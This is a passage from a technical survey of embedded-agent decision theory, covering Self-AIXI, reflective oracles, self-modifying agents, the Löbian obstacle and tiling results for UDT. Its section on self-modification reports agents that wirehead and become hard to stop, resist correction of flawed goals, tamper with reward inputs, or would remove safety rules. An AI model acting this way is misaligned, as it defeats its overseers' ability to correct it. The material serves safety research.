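A sequential planner reasons like a possibilist, and a one-step planner reasons like an actualist. But possibilism doesn't support sequential planning when the hardware is faulty, because the possibilist's argument depends on the later action being up to the agent. The professor fails because he won't choose to write, whereas the faulty swimmer sinks even when it selects "swim". Actualism doesn't endorse every one-step planner that stays ashore, either. If the agent would in fact swim, an actualist would tell it to jump, and an agent that stays ashore in that case has made a false prediction about itself.

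The philosopher Douglas Portmore takes a middle position called securitism. On this view, the professor should accept if he could now form an intention that would lead him to write the review. This seems a sensible test for an embedded agent too, because it depends on what the agent's present state can bring about. To apply the test, the agent still needs to know how its present intentions affect its later behaviour.

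### Using one's own later actions as evidence

An agent that expects to act in a certain way can also treat that expectation as evidence about the world. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) extends CDT and EDT to agents that make a series of choices. In this setting, the environment has a hidden state that may influence both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent has a model μ of the whole process, which includes probabilities for its own actions.

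They found two natural ways to extend EDT. In sequential action-evidential decision theory, the agent uses only its next action as evidence about the next percept:

$$V(ha)=\sum_{e}\mu(e\mid ha)\,\big[u(e)+V(hae)\big]$$

In sequential policy-evidential decision theory, it also uses all the actions that it would take later under its policy π:

$$V(ha)=\sum_{e}\mu(e\mid ha,\ \pi_{\text{later}})\,\big[u(e)+V(hae)\big]$$

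Here *u*(*e*) is the utility of the percept, and *V*(*hae*) is the value of continuing with π. CDT has only one natural extension, because it never treats the agent's actions as evidence about the hidden state.

The formulas can be applied to a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look into the opaque box before it chooses. Once it knows what is inside, taking only that box gives it no further good news, so it will take both. Suppose Omega is right 99% of the time, and the agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the million is there. Not looking and then taking only the opaque box has an expected value of $990,000 under either version of EDT.

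The two agents value looking differently. The action-evidential agent doesn't treat its later choice as evidence about what it will see, so it expects to find the million half the time and to take both boxes either way, which is worth $501,000. The policy-evidential agent reasons that an agent that would take both boxes has probably found the million missing, so it values looking at $11,000. Both avoid looking because they don't trust their later selves to leave the second box behind.

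In another example from Everitt and colleagues, the policy-evidential and action-evidential agents act differently. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. If the agent doesn't see the doctor, it may meet a kitten. Both agents would refuse to stroke the kitten, since stroking is evidence of infection. The policy-evidential agent counts this refusal as evidence of good health before it meets a kitten, even though it may never meet one, and so it skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent draws no such conclusion until it meets a kitten, so it pays for the test.

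Everitt and colleagues require such an agent's policy to be time consistent, which means that the agent must still judge each planned action best when the time comes. Without this requirement, the agent might also try to influence the weather by planning to do something wildly out of character whenever it rained, since following that plan would be evidence against rain. If it did rain, the strange action would usually be a poor choice, so a time-consistent agent can't adopt the plan.

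Time consistency ensures that the agent won't want to abandon its plan, but not that it will be able to carry it out. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the environment might modify the agent's algorithm and make it deviate from its plan, but they set this problem aside. Both versions of EDT are forms of sequential planning.

### Predicting one's own choice

The model μ has to give every action some probability above zero, since an EDT agent can't calculate what would follow from an action with probability zero. Several philosophers think an agent shouldn't give its options any probabilities while deciding. Isaac Levi's slogan for this view was that deliberation crowds out prediction. In 1977 Wolfgang Spohn argued that a decision model should contain no probabilities for the actions under consideration.

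One argument for this view starts from the common explanation of probabilities as the odds at which someone would bet. If we offer the swimmer a bet on "I will jump", it can win by jumping, so the bet gives it a new reason to jump. Its odds then reflect what it is willing to do for money rather than what it believed before the bet. Levi also argued that an agent that is already certain what it will do has only one option left, and so has nothing to decide.

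Alan Hájek replies in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) that people often do have such probabilities, and that betting is an imperfect measure of belief in other cases too. Someone choosing lunch can be fairly sure of ordering the usual dish and still read the menu. This reply seems right about moderate confidence, but Levi's point about certainty is harder to dismiss, because an agent certain of its action can run into the problems of the five-and-ten case.

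Wyeth remarks that AIXI fits Levi's slogan because its formula contains no probabilities for its own actions. But the slogan applies only to the choice an agent is making now, so Professor Procrastinate can still predict what he will do next month, when the choice will belong to a later self. One-step planning needs only this weaker kind of self-prediction. A one-step planner can choose its present action freely and still estimate how likely it is to swim once it is in the water.

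### Self-AIXI

A one-step planner needs to learn how it behaves. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues) presents an agent, Self-AIXI, that does this by Bayesian reasoning. The main motive was efficiency. AIXI searches through every possible future at each step, then discards the work. An agent that learns to predict the results of its own planning can reuse them, as some successful game-playing programs do.

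Self-AIXI keeps two lists of hypotheses, one of environments and one of policies that it might be following. It chooses

$$a_t=\arg\max_a\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h)\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h)\;Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)$$

where *w* is the weight of environment ν, ω is the weight of policy π, and *Q* is the value of taking action *a* in ν and following π afterwards. Each percept changes the weights of the environments, and each action changes the weights of the policies. A policy gains weight if it gave a high probability to the action that the agent took.

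For example, suppose the agent on the island has two hypotheses about itself. Under one it always swims, and under the other it sinks half the time. If each has a weight of 50%, the agent's probability of swimming is 75%, so it stays ashore. Suppose somebody then pushes it in and it swims. The probability rises to 83%, then to 90% after a second swim and 94% after a third. This is above the threshold of 91%, so the agent will now jump by itself. Without the pushes, the probability would have stayed at 75%.

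The same kind of learning protects the agent from action corruption. If its records show that it usually smashes things in the radioactive room, it will expect to smash something on its next visit, so it will stay out.

Self-AIXI can also improve over time. At each step it takes the action that looks best given its current prediction of its later behaviour, so it does at least as well as it predicted. That action becomes part of its history, from which it learns to expect more such improvements in future. Catt and colleagues compared practical approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI in five environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in the other two.

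Catt and colleagues also proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's, on two conditions. First, Self-AIXI's list of policies must include its own. They gave no example of such a list. Second, its policy must be "sensible off-policy". Roughly, this means that the gap between the best possible value and the value the agent predicts for itself must not be much larger after the worst action it could take than it usually is after the actions it does take.

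In Sink or Swim, an agent that gives itself an 80% chance of swimming values its position after a jump at −12. The best possible value there is 10, so the gap is 22. If the agent expects to stay ashore, the gap ashore is only about 10. The second condition excludes this case because, for an agent that cares almost as much about later rewards as about immediate ones, it requires the gap after a jump to be at most slightly larger than the gap ashore.

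Catt and colleagues conjecture that their agent meets the condition except in exotic cases. Wyeth objects that this comes close to assuming the conclusion, because it amounts to assuming the agent knows it would swim if it jumped. The objection is persuasive, since Sink or Swim is not an exotic case. The theorem shows that accurate self-prediction can replace planning, but it doesn't explain how an agent comes to predict itself accurately in situations it avoids.

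### Joint AIXI

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, so its choice of action gives it no evidence about its environment, even if the environment contains a copy of it. Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI removes this separation by predicting actions and percepts as one sequence. When it acts, it gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted the action, which changes what it expects to see next. In this respect it follows sequential action-evidential decision theory.

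Joint AIXI can fail even in the environment that copies its actions. For the action sequences that make it fail, the probability it assigns to the whole correct percept sequence shrinks towards zero, whereas the probability ordinary AIXI assigns stays above some fixed positive number. The usual proof that AIXI learns to predict its environment therefore doesn't apply to joint AIXI.

Rescaling joint AIXI's probabilities at each step so that they add up to one restores learning in deterministic environments. It is an open problem whether this also holds in environments that involve chance, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

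Joint AIXI has to predict its own actions, but no hypothesis on its list describes an agent as powerful as itself. It also still plans sequentially, so although it can learn that it tends to smash pumps in the radioactive room, it estimates the room's value by assuming it will clean.

### Reflective oracles

Two agents that try to predict each other face a similar difficulty. Suppose each has a list of strategies the other might follow, and each works out its best response. Agent 1's best response may not be on agent 2's list. If we add it, agent 2's beliefs change, and its best response may change too. That new response may be missing from agent 1's list. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. A solution is a list of strategies that contains the best responses of agents that use the list.

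An even simpler obstacle to self-prediction is that a program able to work out its own output in advance could return the opposite. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this program return 1 with a probability greater than *q*?", even about programs that consult the same oracle. It answers yes if the probability is above *q* and no if it is below *q*. If the probability is exactly *q*, the oracle may give either answer at random, which avoids the contradiction.

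Suppose a program asks an oracle whether the program will return 1 with a probability greater than one half. It returns 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no". Always answering "yes" or always answering "no" would be a mistake, because the program would then always do the opposite of what the oracle said. But the oracle can answer "yes" half the time. The program then returns 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and the oracle has made no mistake.

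*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses such oracles to solve the grain of truth problem. Its class of strategies contains every computable strategy, as well as the best response to any reasonable beliefs about which strategies in the class the other players are using. Agents that play these best responses can therefore model opponents as capable as themselves. When they repeat a known game indefinitely, they come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. A modified version that adds some randomness to its exploration does so even when the players don't know the rules.

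The same construction gives Self-AIXI a suitable list of policies. Wyeth and colleagues build a self-predicting agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy, which Catt and colleagues lacked as an example. They also prove that the oracle's answers are limit-computable, so an ordinary program can approximate them more and more closely but can't compute how close it is. This result is encouraging for the theory, but it doesn't give a bounded agent a way to predict an equally powerful agent within a useful time.

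### Self-reflective AIXI

Wyeth combines these ideas in an agent called self-reflective AIXI. Like joint AIXI, it predicts actions and percepts together, but it also has a reflective oracle, so its hypotheses include its own behaviour. It plans only one step ahead. It can therefore learn about the world from its own actions and allow for the possibility that something will interfere with its later actions.

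Wyeth considers two kinds of action corruption. In the first, the agent has lost control of its actions, so every selection is equally good. In the second, there is a small, equal chance that the agent's selection will change into some other action, and selecting the action it wants is still best. As long as the agent has learned to predict what happens, it chooses correctly in both cases, without having to reconstruct its past selections as hardened AIXI does.

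Self-reflective AIXI has no defence if something systematically swaps its actions. With the garden robot's crossed wires, hardened AIXI can learn to select "water" to make the robot wait, but self-reflective AIXI would keep selecting "wait". Wyeth finds this acceptable in a decision theory, but it would not satisfy the robot's owner, who could get a better result from an agent that learned what its commands do.

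Self-reflective AIXI also gives every finite history a nonzero probability, so it can always work out the value of an action, even after reading its own source code. But the probability it gives an action may become extremely small as it learns about itself, and Wyeth leaves open what happens then. A tiny probability may not be enough for sensible choices, as in the example of the robot that would turn right only if a cosmic ray had struck it.

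#### The theorem on self-trust

If an agent controls its actions, doubts about itself should not reduce its performance much. Wyeth tried to prove this for self-reflective AIXI. When an agent is certain of its environment and of always planning in its usual way, choosing the best action one step at a time is as good as planning the whole future. The theorem was meant to extend this result to agents that are nearly certain. In a deterministic environment, an agent with enough confidence in its own planning would get arbitrarily close to the best possible result.

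Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken. The gap is in the first lemma, which was supposed to show that the agent never seriously undervalues an action. The proof replaces the value the agent predicts after each step with the value of its best next action, and repeats this many steps into the future. The replacement is wrong for actions the agent doesn't take, because the agent may underestimate their value.

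In Sink or Swim, suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that it follows its usual planning rule and that this rule keeps it ashore. This main hypothesis gives jumping a probability of zero, so it doesn't affect the agent's predictions about what would happen after a jump. Those predictions come entirely from the remaining 0.1% of its beliefs. If most of those beliefs involve sinking, the agent stays ashore, and its main hypothesis turns out to be correct. An agent can thus predict its own behaviour accurately and confidently and still misjudge what it would do in another situation.

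Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated, but thinks a special "cooperative" kind of reflective oracle might repair it. Even a repaired theorem would require the designer to give the agent a high prior probability that it plans as intended. Wyeth finds this clumsy and would prefer to give the agent that knowledge through logical statements.

### Predicting oneself and others together

The embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues also use a single set of beliefs for themselves and their surroundings, which can change how they act in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If *s* is the agent's probability that its opponent will make the same choice as it does, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2*s* and defecting has an expected payoff of 3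 − 2*s*, so the agent cooperates if *s* is above 75%.

An agent such as Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. It therefore believes its opponent is equally likely to cooperate whatever it does itself, so it defects in a single game. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an embedded agent whose initial beliefs are separate in this way behaves just like a dualistic one. They also argue that an agent should expect some connection between itself and the world, because a world with two agents that share a program has a shorter description than a world with two unrelated agents.

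Wyeth considers the separation less important. With a reflective oracle, separate and joint beliefs give probabilities that differ by at most a constant factor, so enough evidence can overcome the difference. Self-AIXI can come close to learning that it is embedded, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it isn't. These results are compatible. A constant factor matters little to an agent with a long history, but it may determine what an agent does in its only game against a twin.

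Meulemans and colleagues also describe agents that lie between the two ways of planning. A *k*-step planner assumes that it will choose the best action for the next *k* steps, including the present one, and then relies on its prediction of itself:

$$Q^{k}(h,a)=\sum_{e}\rho(e\mid ha)\Big[(1-\gamma)\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^{k-1}(hae,a')\Big]$$

Here γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, and *Q*¹ is the value that a one-step planner would use. A two-step planner would solve Sink or Swim because it would choose both the jump and the swim, but it would also overlook a fault that made it sink straight after jumping. If the crossing took ten strokes and the agent could sink at any of them, two steps would no longer be enough. Increasing *k* gives the agent more self-trust but also makes it overlook interference over a longer period.

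Under further assumptions, Meulemans and colleagues show that a planner with any value of *k* approaches full sequential planning. At first it plans *k* steps ahead. As it learns to predict this behaviour, its estimate of what happens after those steps comes to include another *k* steps of good planning, and so on. These assumptions must exclude cases like Sink or Swim, in which a one-step planner may never enter the water and so never learn that it would swim.

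## Agents that can rewrite themselves

An agent that doesn't trust itself to carry out a plan could try to change its own program so that it would. In Sink or Swim, an agent that doubts whether it would swim may stay ashore. If it could first rewrite its program so that it always swims, jumping would be worth 10. But the agent uses its present program to choose the edit, so a fault in that program can lead to a bad edit, and the new program may then make further edits.

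### Changing a policy or a utility function

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines two kinds of self-modification. In both, every action has one part that affects the world and another that changes the agent.

In policy modification, the agent chooses the policy it will follow from the next step onwards:

$$a_t=(\check a_t,\ \pi_{t+1})$$

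Here *ǎ* is the ordinary part of the action, such as watering the vegetable bed, and π is the new policy. That policy then selects the next action, which includes choosing another policy. An agent that wants no change selects the policy it already has.

In utility modification, the agent chooses a new utility function instead. Its later self then does whatever is best according to that function, so changing the agent's goals also changes its policy.

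An agent can change its behaviour without modifying itself in this sense. A Q-learning agent acts differently as it gains experience, but a single fixed policy determines how it responds to every possible history. A robot that plugs itself into a terminal and patches its code does modify itself, as does a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer.

The model gives the agent more power than any real agent has, because it can make any change at any step and every change works. Everitt and colleagues chose this as the hardest case, since an agent with less access to its code has fewer ways to go wrong.

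### Three ways to value a change

What such an agent does depends on how it values the future. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent, which they call hedonistic, ignorant and realistic. A realistic agent values an action at

$$Q(h,a)=\sum_{e}\rho(e\mid h\check a)\,\big[u_{\text{now}}(h')+\gamma\,V^{\pi_{\text{next}}}(h')\big]$$

where *h*′ is the history after the action and the percept, and γ again discounts later steps. The agent judges the future by its present utility function, *u*_now, and expects the new policy, π_next, to choose its later actions. A hedonistic agent judges each later moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but expects its present policy to go on choosing its actions, whatever edits it makes.

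Suppose the garden robot can edit its program tonight and considers only tomorrow. Its present program waters only under a clear sky, which is worth 7.6 on average. The robot could instead change its utility function so that every result scores 10. Tomorrow's robot would then have no reason to prefer one action to another, so suppose it always waits. By its present utility function, always waiting is worth 5.

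| Agent | Judges tomorrow by | Expects tomorrow's robot to | Value of no edit | Value of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Tomorrow's utilities | Do anything, since every result scores 10 | 7.6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Tonight's utilities | Water only under a clear sky | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Realistic | Tonight's utilities | Always wait | 7.6 | 5 |

The hedonistic robot makes the edit, and Everitt and colleagues prove that giving every situation the highest score is always an optimal choice for such an agent. Afterwards it may care only about surviving to keep its high score, which could make it hard to stop, or it may not care whether anyone shuts it down. In their example, an agent that plays chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it type a command setting its utility to the maximum, so it no longer needs to win.

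The ignorant robot values every edit to its program equally, including one that would wreck the program, so it may damage itself by accident. Agents built on a dualistic picture of the world are usually ignorant in this way.

The realistic robot does not change its utility function. It foresees that if it did, it would neglect the garden tomorrow, and it still cares about the garden when it makes the choice.

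### When an agent keeps its goals

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to preserve its goals, because a future self with the same goals is more likely to achieve them. The garden robot example shows that, to preserve its goals, an intelligent agent must also foresee what its edits will do and judge the results by its present goals.

For realistic agents, Everitt and colleagues prove that if the first policy is optimal, every policy the agent later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. The argument goes as follows:

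1. Suppose the agent considers a new policy that would act badly after some percept.
2. The agent gives every percept a probability above zero, so it expects this flaw to cost it something.
3. It therefore values the new policy below its present one and doesn't adopt it.
4. The policy it does adopt is also optimal by the original utilities, so the same argument applies at the next step.

The agent may still make harmless changes, such as switching to a faster program that behaves the same way. Its designers therefore don't have to build a penalty for self-modification into its utility function, and such a penalty might also block useful improvements. Bill Hibbard showed in 2012 that at least one optimal policy makes no modifications, but that is also true of ignorant agents. Everitt and colleagues showed that for realistic agents, every optimal policy avoids harmful self-modification.

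The proof requires that the agent optimise perfectly at the start, that it know the effect of each edit, and that nobody else edit it. The agent's utilities and its beliefs about percepts must also be modification-independent, meaning that an edit matters only through what the agent then does in the world. Everitt and colleagues regard this as mainly a technical assumption, and a reasonable one if the agent's internals are secure. But it excludes much of what makes embedded agents difficult. If Omega will examine an agent's program tomorrow and then fill the boxes, an edit tonight can directly change what the agent finds in them.

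The theorem also covers only situations that the agent reaches. A new policy may prescribe bad actions in situations that its own choices rule out. These flaws do not affect what the agent does, but they could reduce its reward if a predictor bases that reward on what the agent would have done in those situations.

Keeping the original goals is not always desirable. If the designers made a mistake in the utility function, a realistic agent will resist correction. If the agent is supposed to learn its goals from people and this changes its utility function, it will prefer to stop learning them. It may also remove any random exploration from its program, since exploring usually lowers its expected utility. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent interfering with its inputs, as Ring and Orseau's agents did with the delusion box. A realistic chess agent won't redefine winning, but it might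 tamper with the chessboard program so that it always receives a high reward.

### How small errors grow

No real agent optimises perfectly. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) add four kinds of imperfection to the model of Everitt and colleagues. An agent may choose actions slightly worse than the best one, or have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs, or too little concern for the future.

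They measure the loss at step *t* by comparing the agent, after all its edits, with an unmodified agent in the same situation. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, so the most an agent can gain from any point onwards is 1/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.9, this maximum is 10. With an error ε of 0.01, their formulas give these limits on the loss:

| Imperfection | What ε measures | Limit at step 1 | Limit at step 67 |
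|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of action | Total value lost by the choice | 0.01 | 10 |
| Utility function | Error in the utility of each step | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Beliefs | Error in the probabilities of percepts | 1.65 | 1.65 |

The starting limits are not comparable because ε measures something different in each row. More importantly, only the limit for imperfect choices grows. The limit for excessive impatience is also fixed, and it depends on how far the agent's γ is from the correct one.

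For imperfect choices, the limit at step *t* is

$$\min\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

so it rises exponentially until the agent could be losing everything. In the example it reaches about 0.1 at step 23 and 1 at step 45.

This happens because the agent discounts the future when it chooses an edit. Suppose that on the first day it can adopt a program that works perfectly for 66 days and then earns nothing. Judged on the first day, the loss is 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or slightly less than 0.01. That is within the agent's margin of error, so it may adopt the program. By day 67, however, it has replaced its original program and lost everything it could still have gained. An agent that couldn't edit itself would choose again on day 67 with its original program, and would lose at most 0.01 by that choice.

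Errors in knowledge don't accumulate in this way. An agent with slightly wrong beliefs still optimises perfectly by those beliefs, so it rejects any edit it believes is harmful. It keeps making the same mistakes but doesn't develop worse ones.

Tětek and colleagues stress that their limits describe the worst case and that many agents would do much better. There is also little to worry about if the discounting reflects what we care about, because a disaster on day 67 counts for almost nothing on day one. But designers often discount the future only because planning far ahead takes too much computation. They would care about day 67 as much as day one, and the agent's small margin of error would not protect them. An agent with a higher γ deteriorates more slowly. At γ = 0.99, with the same error, the limit reaches its maximum only at step 918.

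An agent that knew it was imperfect might be more cautious. Tětek and colleagues doubt that this knowledge would be enough, because the agent's reasoning about its errors would be subject to the same errors. They leave open whether an agent would be more reluctant to edit itself if it could reason about its own limits more precisely than about the rest of the world.

### Checking a successor by proof

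Another safeguard is to require a check before every change. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) models a certifier that decides whether to approve replacing program *p* with program *q*. The certifier might be a set of tests or a tool that analyses code. The paper uses Kleene's recursion theorem, which guarantees that programs can use their own complete descriptions, to prove an impossibility result. A candidate program could, for instance, run the certifier on itself, then behave badly if approved and well if rejected. A certifier that always gives an answer would be wrong about this candidate either way. This is a serious problem when the certifier has to judge an adversary's programs, but an agent that writes its own successor can at least try to write one that is easy to check.

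The strictest check is a mathematical proof. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, for example, may rewrite any part of its code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty with agents that rely on proof in 2013. Suppose a robot takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that uses the same proof system and follows the same rule. It might reason like this:

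1. The successor will take action X only if it has proved that X is safe.
2. So if the successor takes X, there is a proof that X is safe.
3. If there is a proof that X is safe, then X is safe.
4. Therefore, whatever the successor does will be safe.

The robot can't justify step 3. By Löb's theorem, it can prove that step only when it can already prove that X is safe. The robot would therefore have to prove in advance that each of its successor's actions is safe. This is the Löbian obstacle, which the wiki entry *tiling agents* describes as an agent's inability to prove that its successors' conclusions will be true.

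The robot could approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system, since a strong system can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. But that successor would need an even weaker system for its own successor, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

Checking every action in advance would also defeat much of the purpose of building a successor, which is usually to find good actions that the robot has not thought of. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore proposed the Vingean Principle, which says that a theory of trust between agents should allow for a successor whose actions the first agent can't predict. Trust then has to rest on general facts about how the successor makes decisions.

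### From proof to probability

An agent that maximises expected utility doesn't need a proof of step 3. It can build a successor because it thinks an action is 99% likely to be safe if the successor judges it safe. Demski and colleagues recount that Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, so the agent can have this confidence without having already judged each action itself.

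Avoiding the obstacle doesn't give the agent a reason to trust its successor, however. The laws of probability also allow the agent to think its successor will usually be wrong, even if the successor is reliable. Armstrong did not prove that any particular agent would trust its successors, and proving this would require further assumptions about what the agent believes about itself.

Researchers began with logic because it had well-developed tools for self-reference, which probability theory lacked. Reflective oracles later provided such tools for probability theory. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for researchers to work on the problem, Demski objects that an oracle makes trust too easy because it lets an agent foresee the output of any program, including its successor.

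Demski has since lost interest in the proof-based approach. In a comment on the same page, Demski argues that probabilistic results can be strong enough, and that it is better to establish the safety of a whole system than to prove each of its actions safe. Reasoning similar to Löb's may still help explain how agents cooperate.

### Trust between an agent's moments

Demski and colleagues treat an agent as a series of moments, each of which makes one decision. They call an earlier moment the trustor and a later one the trustee. The trustor trusts the trustee if it does not prefer to modify the trustee when given the opportunity. Whether it does depends on the modifications available. A robot that can only slow down its later self may leave it alone, but the same robot might rewrite its later self's goals if it could.

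A set of properties tiles if an agent that has those properties is not motivated to change them. The name comes from tiles that repeat across a floor. A property rarely tiles by itself. For example, an argument that a robot will keep a rule against harming people will depend on how the robot forms beliefs and makes plans, so we also have to show that it will keep those features.

Causal decision theory (CDT) does not tile, meaning that an agent that follows it can prefer to replace itself with one that does not. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem, Omega will examine the agent's program tomorrow and then fill the boxes, and that Omega is right 99% of the time. Tonight the agent can rewrite itself so that it will take only the opaque box. The edit would cause Omega to make a different prediction, so the agent expects $990,000 if it makes the edit. Otherwise, it expects to take both boxes and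 get $11,000. A CDT agent would therefore make the edit.

Demski and colleagues consider a decision theory in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to another theory. This test also matters for machines that can't edit themselves. *Seeking Collaborators* points out that if an AI system would remove its safety rules given the chance, its designers are in effect fighting it, because they must make sure it never gets that chance.

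Trust in this sense means only that the agent expects, by its own beliefs and goals, to gain nothing from a change. An agent can therefore pass the test without being good. For example, a realistic agent with a badly chosen utility function will trust a successor that shares the mistake.

### Which versions of UDT tile

Wei Dai proposed two versions of UDT. UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, as the response to the observation *o* that the agent has just made, while UDT 1.1 chooses the whole policy together:

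$$\text{UDT 1.0:}\quad \pi^*(o)=\arg\max_{a}E[u\mid \pi^*(o)=a]$$

$$\text{UDT 1.1:}\quad \pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}E[u\mid \pi^*=\pi]$$

Here π\* is the agent's own policy and *E* is the expected value according to its prior.

UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 can disagree when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is its second turn. It wins $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. UDT 1.1 compares whole policies and chooses green twice. UDT 1.0 compares only the options for the present press. It presses red if its prior gives the other press more than a two-thirds chance of being red no matter which button it presses now. A UDT 1.0 agent that could foresee this would have a reason to rewrite itself to follow UDT 1.1.

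#### Choosing the whole policy

The proof that UDT 1.1 tiles is short. Demski and colleagues assume that a policy's value depends only on the outward behaviour it produces, an assumption they call policy fairness. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it. For example, instead of rewiring itself with a soldering iron, a robot could pretend to do so and then act as the rewired robot would have acted. By policy fairness, the two policies have the same value, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

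Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because otherwise an environment could punish agents just for staying the same. But the assumption fails when the environment reads the agent's code. An agent that expected to meet the Omega that skims a program's opening lines would have good reason to rewrite them.

Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying for another reason. UDT 1.1 fixes every response in a single calculation, so the agent never has to trust a decision it hasn't yet worked out, but a realistic agent has to do new thinking when it meets a new situation.

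#### Choosing one action at a time

UDT 1.0 does leave later decisions for later. Demski and colleagues first prove that it tiles if it has no coordination problems. Roughly, they assume that whenever a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its actions also looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately. This rules out the trap with the buttons. They admit that the proof relies too heavily on this assumption, which amounts to saying that the agent already believes its own decisions are good.

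Their main theorem replaces this assumption and the general fairness assumption with five others:

- **Limited self-modification.** Each self-modifying action changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and can't force it to modify itself again.
- **Fine-grained fairness.** Rewiring oneself to take a later action is worth the same as pretending to rewire oneself and then taking that action anyway.
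- **Faith in joint argmax.** The agent expects the later action that its search for the best pair of actions would select to be worth at least as much as the best action it could name now.
- **Action coordination.** The agent is certain that the later action that looks best separately also belongs to the best pair.
- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, although it may not know what it will choose.

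Suppose the garden robot considers rewiring itself tonight so that it will water tomorrow. The proof then runs as follows:

1. By fine-grained fairness, rewiring is worth the same as pretending to rewire tonight and watering tomorrow.
2. That pair of actions can't be worth more than the best pair available.
3. By faith in joint argmax, the robot can do at least as well by choosing well tonight and leaving tomorrow's action to a search for the best pair.
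4. By action coordination, that search would select the same action tomorrow as UDT 1.0.
5. The robot already knows that it will follow UDT 1.0 tomorrow, so it only has to choose the best ordinary action tonight.

Rewiring is therefore no better than the best action that leaves the robot's program unchanged. Unlike the agent in the theorem about UDT 1.1, this robot trusts a later decision without knowing what it will be.

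### What the robot still has to know

The robot must still know or overestimate how good tomorrow's decision will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before finding it, and concede that it almost breaks the Vingean Principle. The robot must also form expectations about its own expectations, which requires a theory of self-reference that no one can yet compute in practice.

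The last assumption in the list is equally demanding for an embedded agent. Under it, the robot is certain that it will still be following UDT 1.0 tomorrow, and its edits are certain to work. Because the theorem assumes this certainty, it gives the robot no reason to think that its program will stay unchanged overnight. The theorem shows that the robot has no reason to interfere with its later decisions if it already knows that it will make them in its usual way, but a robot in a radioactive room can't know this.

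The follow-up paper *Communication & Trust* removes part of this idealisation by giving every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. The earlier work had treated self-modifying actions as a separate class whose effects were known and certain, as Demski reported in *understanding trust project update* in January 2026. Demski calls the change an incremental improvement. It suits embedded agents better, since any action that affects an agent's surroundings may also affect its hardware. Tětek and colleagues, whose own model relies on special actions for self-modification, say that without a clear boundary between an agent and its environment, it may be impossible to define which actions modify the agent.

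Another line of work tries to weaken faith in joint argmax. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* lets the agent misjudge the value of its later choice by some amount ε. It shows that the error carries through the proof without growing, so self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε. If the agent learns from experience and meets certain conditions, this apparent advantage shrinks to zero on average in the long run. The agent could still make occasional large errors, though, and one might be enough to cause a harmful edit.

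One condition is that the agent's response to one observation carries no information about its response to another, which is hard to accept when all its responses come from the same program. The paper offers a weaker condition for agents that can accept less than the best possible result. For agents that can't, it proposes an obligation to explore. But a realistic agent may want to remove exploration from its program, as Everitt and colleagues warned, so the obligation would have to tile too.

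Demski and colleagues expect a more realistic theory will have to deal with agents that haven't worked out all the consequences of what they know. They build on logical induction, a method for giving probabilities to mathematical statements before proving them and improving those probabilities over time. Sam Eisenstat has a limited tiling result for agents of this kind, but there is still no satisfactory version of UDT for them. In *What comes with cheap math?*, Demski describes a newer project, done with Anson Berns and AI systems, on when one such reasoner should trust another. The project sets updatelessness aside, and its agents take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

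Demski and colleagues think future theorems could allow much larger self-modifications than a change to a single response, but they expect some limits to remain for agents that learn. An agent can try a temporary change, see how well it works, and decide whether to use it again. But it will never have seen all the consequences of a permanent change, however long it waits.

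## Updateless strategies and the case for them

An agent has less reason to rewrite itself if it already acts on the plan it would have chosen in advance. An agent following updateless decision theory (UDT) always acts this way. It finds the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior, then does what that policy prescribes for its actual observation. Planning this way made no difference to the garden robot's behaviour, but it matters when the environment responds to what the agent would have done in a different situation.

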